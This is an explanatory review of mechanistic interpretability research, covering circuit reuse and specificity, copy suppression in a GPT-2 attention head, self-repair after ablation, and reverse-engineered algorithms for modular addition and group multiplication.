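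The overlap was much lower when the task was to name a country's capital or to complete a range of years, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The circuit for years has 18 parts, and three of them are also in the name circuit. The circuit for capitals has 16, and the four it shares with the name circuit are all mover heads. The comparison is not quite fair, because the circuits for years and capitals include MLPs, which Merullo and colleagues left running when they traced the name and colour circuits. Still, it suggests that the 78% overlap is unusual. They had picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task.

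The overlap also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Most of the top heads were still mover heads, so the larger models may use different heads to do the same kind of work in each task.

### Parts that every task needs

Two circuits may overlap heavily only because both contain parts the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that earlier studies of reuse, including the one on Colored Objects, did not rule this out. They propose that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example of the task to the next, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

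They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: the name task, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used gradients to estimate how much each part of the model affected the answer. The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for that example, $C_i$. The circuit for the task, $S$, contained every part that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

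$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

$$\text{Gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Li and Subramani did all of this twice, once with whole attention heads and whole MLPs as the units and once with individual neurons. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLPs in total, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons.

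| Unit | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were very consistent across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but very few of the neurons that mattered on one example recurred across the task. A second method of estimating importance gave the same pattern, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. In preliminary tests on one model, the features of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to split activations into simpler parts) gave results much like those for neurons.

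The low specificity of the larger units comes largely from the MLPs. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits, and deleting several whole MLPs is likely to damage almost anything a model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. These results therefore don't show that the mover and inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are general-purpose parts, but they are reason to treat a figure such as 78% as weak evidence for a shared algorithm by itself. Merullo and colleagues' experiment redirecting the inhibition heads is much better evidence.

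Some tasks were exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy on that task unchanged, so those neurons were not needed for it. The heads and MLPs that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's were fairly specific to addition. Removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Li and Subramani also note that reuse need not be a defect, since general-purpose parts may allow a model to handle new situations.

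### Several mechanisms in one task

Neuron circuits might be inconsistent because a model handles different examples of a task in different ways. The usual circuit search would not reveal this, because it averages each connection's importance over all the examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks. One was addition, and the other was to say what one box contains, given a list of which object is in which box.

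In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes (1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than ablating everything). The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher who saw only that circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model had one mechanism for both tasks. But of the circuit's connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the boxes circuit and 28% from both.

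Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the difficulty, the wording or the kind of thing the prompts were about, such as "Person X" instead of a name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other comparable variants of the same task, which gave 136 pairs across three models. A circuit counted as transferring to another variant if it was as faithful there as the circuit found on that variant, allowing for noise.

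| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

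The most common result, transfer in one direction, is hard to interpret because one variant may use everything the other uses and a little more. The circuits for the altered name prompts, for example, contained all 110 of the original connections and 10 or 20 new ones. Calling such a pair two mechanisms would be misleading. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total. The allowance for noise also covers only the choice of test prompts, not the possibility that a second search on the same variant might have produced a different circuit.

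As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose recording which connections matter on each example, grouping examples with similar records, and finding a circuit for each group. When they gave this method a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences, every group contained examples from only one of the two tasks. The method also separated the variants fairly well in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, its groups showed no more consistent structure than random ones.

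Other evidence also suggests that the name task itself involves more than one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual name prompts fall into families according to the prompt's template. The same name mover head could receive quite different signals in different templates and still perform its usual function.

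### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues also show how easily researchers could mistake one mechanism for several. They used a copying task in which a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they ran three searches on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control set, which produced 75 circuits in total.

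The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences hardly mattered when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on words from the other bands. Connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. The connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between runs on rare and common words also showed that the model's representations of the two are interchangeable. The researchers call this apparent specialisation of the circuits "phantom specialization".

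Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits that worked equally well. A network often has several routes that can do the same job. A search that removes connections one at a time has to keep some routes and drop others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. There is a proof that explanations are not unique for much smaller networks, and these results suggest that the same is true for language models.

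A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference in both the circuits' structure and their function. The negative result still does not rule out very small effects or differences inside a single component.

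These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed much more than word frequency. On their task of completing repeated sequences, which is close to the copying task, all nine pairs of circuits transferred in both directions. Both studies support testing each circuit on the other's prompts when their structures differ, because the result is better evidence about mechanisms than the difference in structure.

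As with the name circuit, the result also depends on whether the test keeps connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's parts raised its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. If a test keeps them all, a circuit could appear to transfer because of connections that are not in it.

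### How much an overlap figure means

Comparing circuits by their parts has further pitfalls. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They then asked whether an ordinary model shares a circuit with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The same problems arise when comparing circuits across two tasks.

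Sheng and Fu compared the ten most important attention heads in each model and found an overlap of 0.666, but most of this apparent evidence for a shared circuit came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software took tied heads in numerical order for both models, so it tended to pick the same ones. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the models, circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

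A high overlap can also be close to chance. Two searches on the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend that researchers report a random baseline, how they broke ties and which units they compared.

The search method can affect which heads and MLPs end up in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.23 between the circuits that two methods gave for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that one method gave for two different tasks.

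### Who decides what a task is

Researchers usually define a task by choosing a set of prompts and their correct answers, which lets other people check the claim on the same prompts. But the name of a task often covers more than the prompts do. "Indirect object identification", for example, names a grammatical skill, though a model can solve the original sentences without any grammar by choosing the name that isn't repeated.

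In one of Rai and colleagues' variants, the prompts end with "John was given a drink by", and the right answer is still "Mary". Mary is now the giver, so the answer is no longer an indirect object and the label "indirect object identification" doesn't fit. As in the original prompts, though, the answer is the name that appears only once. If researchers decide where a task begins and ends, they should claim to understand it only for the prompts they used. For the original circuit, the claim would be something like "how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, one of them repeated, in 15 templates".

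Rai and colleagues would rather define a task as the set of examples that the model handles with the same mechanism. Looking up the first box and looking up the eighth might then be two tasks, while choosing a name and choosing a colour might both belong to a larger one, selecting from a list of candidates. An explanation could cover much more behaviour than the researchers set out to explain. Merullo and colleagues hope that a fairly small number of such general building blocks will account for much of what language models do. If they are right, researchers could move towards understanding the whole model by studying tasks, without having to find a separate circuit for each one.

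Circuits that serve as building blocks may need additional parts to work together. Sheng and Fu studied proofs that need a single rule and proofs that combine several. In one model, they removed the parts of each combined-proof circuit that were not in the circuits for its individual rules. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%.

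Defining a task by the mechanism the model uses also makes a claim harder to test. Researchers have to find the mechanism before they can say which prompts belong to the task, and what they find depends on their search method. If the explanation fails on a new prompt, they can say that the prompt belongs to a different task. They can avoid this by stating in advance which new prompts the mechanism should handle, but Rai and colleagues acknowledge that assigning new examples to the right group is an unsolved problem. The original account of the name task was at least clear enough for researchers to find prompts it could not explain.

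## One attention head explained on ordinary text

Researchers can avoid defining a task by choosing one part of a model and explaining what it does on any text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Copy Suppression* for one attention head in GPT-2 Small, head 7 of layer 10 (counting both from zero), or 10.7 for short. It is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads from the name task, where it lowers the score of the right answer. The researchers found that on ordinary web text, the head's main role is to lower the score of words the model is about to repeat, which they call copy suppression.

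### How copy suppression works

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Copy suppression happens in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 computes a query that reflects this prediction. The query matches the earlier "love", so the head attends to it.
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the score of "love". Other words, including "war", become more probable.

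The same thing happens after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". Earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, and the head lowers that word's score, which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the earlier layers predict. This method converts the residual stream into word scores partway through the model, as if no layers remained. They ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a public replica of its training data, and sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect. These positions account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a single earlier word was among the ten strongest predictions reaching the head, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

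They also checked the head's weights against GPT-2's whole vocabulary, a test that does not depend on a choice of texts. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token would make it one of the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token would match that token better than any other in the vocabulary. Many of the exceptions to the first result are words like "of" and "the". A model is unlikely to copy these just because they appeared earlier, so there is less copying to suppress.

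### An ablation that keeps only the explanation

The weights show what the head could do in a simplified setting. To measure how much of its actual effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does.

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it can attend to. The first filter kept the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and replaced the others with averages. The second filter reduced each remaining vector to the part that lowers the score of its own token. In the example, this leaves only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the score of "love".

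They then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. As a baseline, they replaced the head's entire direct contribution to the output with an average. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{filtered}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is an average divergence over OpenWebText. The result was 76.9%. If removing the head changed the predictions by 0.1 on this scale, filtering it would change them by only about 0.023. In the 1% of positions where removal mattered most, the figure was 88.1%.

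Other measures and a stricter test gave different figures:

| What the researchers kept | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression (both filters) | Change in predictions | 76.9% |
| Copy suppression (both filters) | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression (both filters) | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention based only on how strongly the model predicts each word | Change in predictions | 25% |
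| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | Change in predictions | 61% |

The two loss figures differ because errors can cancel. The head worsens predictions at almost as many positions as it improves them, and if an explanation leaves out equal amounts of harm and benefit, the average loss doesn't change. The 45% figure includes both omissions, so they don't cancel.

Head 10.7's 76.9% was the highest score, but the test is fairly easy to do well on. The same kind of filtering preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, even though they are not copy suppression heads.

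Some of the unexplained share is probably copy suppression in a looser sense. McDougall and colleagues found many cases where the most suppressed word was a plural, a differently capitalised form or another close relative of the word in the text. When "prisons" appears, for example, the head may suppress "prison" more strongly than "prisons" itself, and the second filter discards that effect. The second filter alone preserved 81.1% and the first alone 95.2%, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes.

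The researchers understand less about what attracts the head's attention. The 25% and 61% figures come from tests that recalculated its attention from the model's predictions and left its output alone. To reach 61%, they had to include related words and fit two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The head's query contains other information that affects its attention, and they do not know what that information represents. They also cannot say exactly when copy suppression will occur or how strong it will be.

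The head could have a second function. The 61% version failed badly in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think the test missed copy suppression in those cases. That makes another common function less likely, but a rare one would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

### What the name task had hidden

In the name task, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers that name's score by the same mechanism as for "love". The head looks harmful here because the task contains only sentences where copying an earlier name is correct. On ordinary text, copying is often a mistake, and the head improves the model's predictions on average.

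The head had also looked like an "anti-induction" head, which works against continuing a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues found that it scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 Small on both behaviours. Researchers had given one mechanism two names because they had observed it on two narrow sets of inputs.

It is less clear why training produces such heads. They may correct copying by earlier layers or keep the model from becoming too confident. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy suppression in small models where the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head. The suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output, so it cannot be correcting an earlier head's mistake. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's predictions instead.

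### Explanations that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a narrow set of inputs can badly mislead researchers. For a neuron in BERT, an earlier Google language model, they found the ten sentences that activated it most strongly and looked for what those sentences had in common.

On questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. On sentences from novels, it responded most to those about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear explanation that seemed well supported.

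Bolukbasi and colleagues found that other neurons behaved similarly. Across four datasets, 25 randomly chosen neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Two annotators judged sets of sentences without knowing which were a neuron's top sentences and which were a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they also found patterns for 82% of directions chosen at random in BERT's activation space. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

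Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how sentences are arranged in that space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close to one another, so they have similar meanings whether or not the direction represents anything. In another dataset, the furthest sentences lie in a different part of the space.

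They recommend testing every explanation on several datasets. The evidence for the account of head 10.7 includes the head's weights and an ablation averaged over ordinary text, not only a list of top examples. However, that text comes from a single dataset, OpenWebText, though it is broad and resembles GPT-2's training data.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why GPT-2 Small still picks the right name after researchers disable the Name Mover Heads. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model offset an ablation by changing their output.

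Suppose one part adds 1 to the score of "Mary", and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Head 10.7 and the other negative head, 11.10, behave like the later part. McDougall and colleagues disabled the three Name Movers and measured how much every later head's contribution to the right answer changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

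The Backup Name Mover Heads compensate in a different way. They normally attend less to the name because of the Name Movers' output, so without that output they attend more to the name and copy it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on general text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the right token's score with how much the score falls when they ablate the head. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in the later layers of several models, but usually incomplete. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

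Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. Before a model converts the residual stream into scores, it rescales the vector to a standard size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

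Because of self-repair, a small drop in performance after an ablation may mean that the part hardly matters or that other parts have compensated. On the name task, for example, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three Name Movers together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Their remedy is to ablate each head twice, once with the Name Movers present and once without them, and look for heads that matter more when the Name Movers are gone. This ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Researchers still have to know which heads to remove first. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches, which mainly need to separate important parts from unimportant ones. Partial self-repair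 will seldom hide a very important head, but it could affect borderline cases.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the idea of a backup switching on is itself a mistake caused by ablation. Removing a part completely gives a single measurement, which cannot distinguish a sudden switch from a gradual response. They therefore changed the signal in steps. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later part $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

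$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the part opposes the signal in the normal model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the part contributes nothing in the normal model and 1 when the signal is gone. It would look like a backup that had switched on, even though its response to the signal never changed.

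Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. This fits copy suppression well and suggests that at least some backup heads also respond gradually. It does not establish a single explanation for self-repair, because three of the ten heads did not follow the rule, and the parts in the true-or-false task were chosen because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity.

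### Programs that imitate attention heads

McDougall and colleagues explained one head out of 144, which took a lot of manual work. Hayes, Li and Andreas automated part of this work for every head in four models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They gave a language model examples of where a head attended and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the same pattern from the text alone. Producing programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

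They scored each program by how much its predicted attention overlapped with the head's real attention. To calculate the overlap, they took the smaller and larger of the two values for each word, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 80% to 20% between two words and a program predicts 50% each, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The best program for each head in GPT-2 Small averaged 69% in the main results, though an appendix gives 61%. When they replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with the programs' output, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by as little as 16% on average.

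These programs cover many more heads than the account of copy suppression, but they explain less about each one. They predict where a head attends, while the model's own weights still determine what the head writes. Hayes and colleagues developed and scored the programs on TinyStories, a collection of deliberately simple stories, so the overlap figures do not show how well the programs describe the heads on ordinary text.

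Many of the heads that the programs matched best attend mostly to the first token and may do little. On question-answering tests, deleting heads from GPT-2 worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half were gone. The perplexity results are better evidence, because replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested in GPT-2.

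A single head may not always be the right thing to explain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and reports that those in attention layers usually extend across several heads. One example is attending to the previous token, which researchers often attribute to individual heads. Even a good description of every head in GPT-2 Small could therefore leave out how the heads work together.

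## A whole small model explained: addition on a clock face

In a small enough network, researchers can try to explain all the parts together, on every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. Adding hours on a clock works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

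The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so the researchers could test their explanation on every possible input.

The model trained on 30% of the pairs. It soon memorised these, but it learned to add the other pairs only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

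### How the model adds

The model places each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $wn$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and stores the point's coordinates, $\cos(wn)$ and $\sin(wn)$. Adding 113 to a number moves it $k$ full turns, back to the same point, so the model never has to calculate a remainder.

Adding two numbers now means adding their angles. The model has only the coordinates, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

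$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The attention heads and neurons compute these. The output weights then score every possible answer $c$ using a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For each possible answer $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers, so the model can store them in its weights, and this step is a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which means $c$ is the right answer.

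Take 100 + 50 with $k = 14$. Each step from one number to the next is then 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 100 sits at 140.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.768, 0.640), and 50 sits at 70.1 degrees, with coordinates (0.341, 0.940). The identities give

$$\cos: (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$$

$$\sin: (0.640)(0.341) + (-0.768)(0.940) \approx -0.504$$

This is the point at 210.3 degrees, the position of 37, so 37 scores 1. Its neighbour 36 scores 0.712. However, eight steps of 44.6 degrees nearly complete a turn, so 29 and 45 both score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer.

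The model avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer, 37, scores 5 and 45 scores 1.40. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score only 2.59.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to look for these circles in the weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the weights that turn numbers into vectors, and later parts of the model used five of those six. The researchers could rebuild the map from neurons to answers, with an error of less than 0.55%, using a cosine and a sine at each of those five frequencies.

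The activations fitted this explanation too. The output weights use only ten directions in the neurons' activations. The values along these directions closely followed $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explained between 93% and 98% of their variance. Most individual neurons were also simple. A formula of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512.

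Ablations showed that the model depends on this structure. Removing any of the five frequencies from the answer scores seriously hurt performance, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When the researchers removed the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a model would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

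The explanation outperforms the model but does not match it exactly. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the answer scores, and 79 neurons do not fit their formulas well. But the model does better without the leftover part of its scores, so that part is unlikely to be a second method of addition. The changes in loss are tiny in absolute terms, because the original loss was only 0.00000024. The evidence for this explanation is far stronger than the evidence for the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, and it covers the neurons as well as the attention heads.

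The explanation also showed what happens during grokking. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the model did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The model memorised answers for about the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circle algorithm until about pass 9,400, with almost no visible improvement on new pairs. Performance on new pairs jumped only in the next phase, when training removed the memorised answers. These measurements do not predict when a jump will come, and they apply only to this task. The analysis took a lot of manual work, which is one reason to train larger models to be simple.

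*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, and its own results on multiplication show how much such success can depend on choosing the right mathematics. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. When the numbers were instead ordered as successive powers of a single number, the networks used only a few frequencies, and their method was to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third), one can add the exponents and look up the fifth power, which is 5.

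### The Clock and the Pizza

A complete account of one network may not hold for another network trained on the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. A network trained with fixed attention weights that did not depend on the input learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

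The Clock has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on other positions. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two points and pass the result to its neurons.

The Pizza algorithm therefore starts from the midpoint of the two points. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$, then

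$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The second factor depends only on the sum of the numbers, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can find the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. This divides the circle into slices, which give the method its name. The method needs only something like an absolute value, which neurons can easily compute.

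The first factor is the algorithm's weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but pairs that come close still get weak scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

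Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right overall and none when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three circles.

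If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, 75% might have looked like fairly good support for the Clock.

As Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in a circle at all. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly similar results with other depths, moduli and amounts of training data, so their account applies to more than one setup, but it does not explain how every network adds. The variants may still have something in common at a more general level, as the title of *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) implies.

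### Two accounts of the same networks

Researchers have also disagreed about networks with the same design and the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the circle algorithm to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other.

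Mathematicians can represent each element $g$ of a group by a matrix $\rho(g)$, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network stores matrices for its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. When $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ leaves everything where it was, and the sum is largest. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the method is the same as the Clock.

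On $S_5$, two such representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Using only that part of the scores lowered the loss on new pairs by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They said they had completely reverse-engineered the networks, and they described a different algorithm. In their account, a typical neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from one particular place to another, such as from second place to fourth. This happens if the first rearrangement moves the object from second place to some intermediate place and the second moves it from there to fourth.

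The neuron can test whether the middle places match by giving each place a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracting one rearrangement's number from the other's. The result is zero only if the places match. Five starting places and five destinations make 25 such tests, which together identify the answer. The rearrangements that move a given object to a given place form a set called a coset. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's inputs were constant within cosets of some kind.

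In 126 of the 128 networks the researchers trained on $S_5$, removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Neurons in these networks turn negative values into zero, so they miss half of the mismatches. The account therefore predicts that a function that makes negative values positive should work better, and the loss fell when the researchers swapped it in.

They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They also showed that the mechanism they proposed would produce the pattern in the scores that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for matrix multiplication. Most of the original evidence was therefore compatible with both accounts.

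Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, such as swapping the two sets of input weights. Another team later repeated the interventions on a network that could not work in the way Stander and colleagues described, and got qualitatively similar results. Passing these tests was therefore only weak support for the account, though failing them could have counted strongly against it.

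### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it shortens a mathematical proof of the network's accuracy. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A good explanation should provide shortcuts. For example, if the network treats a thousand inputs in the same way, a proof may need to check only one of them.

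In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and the tightness of the proven bound. They estimate length from the computation needed to carry out the proof. Tightness is $b/\bar{s}$, where $b$ is the proven lower bound on accuracy and $\bar{s}$ is the true accuracy. The proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a mistaken explanation weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false.

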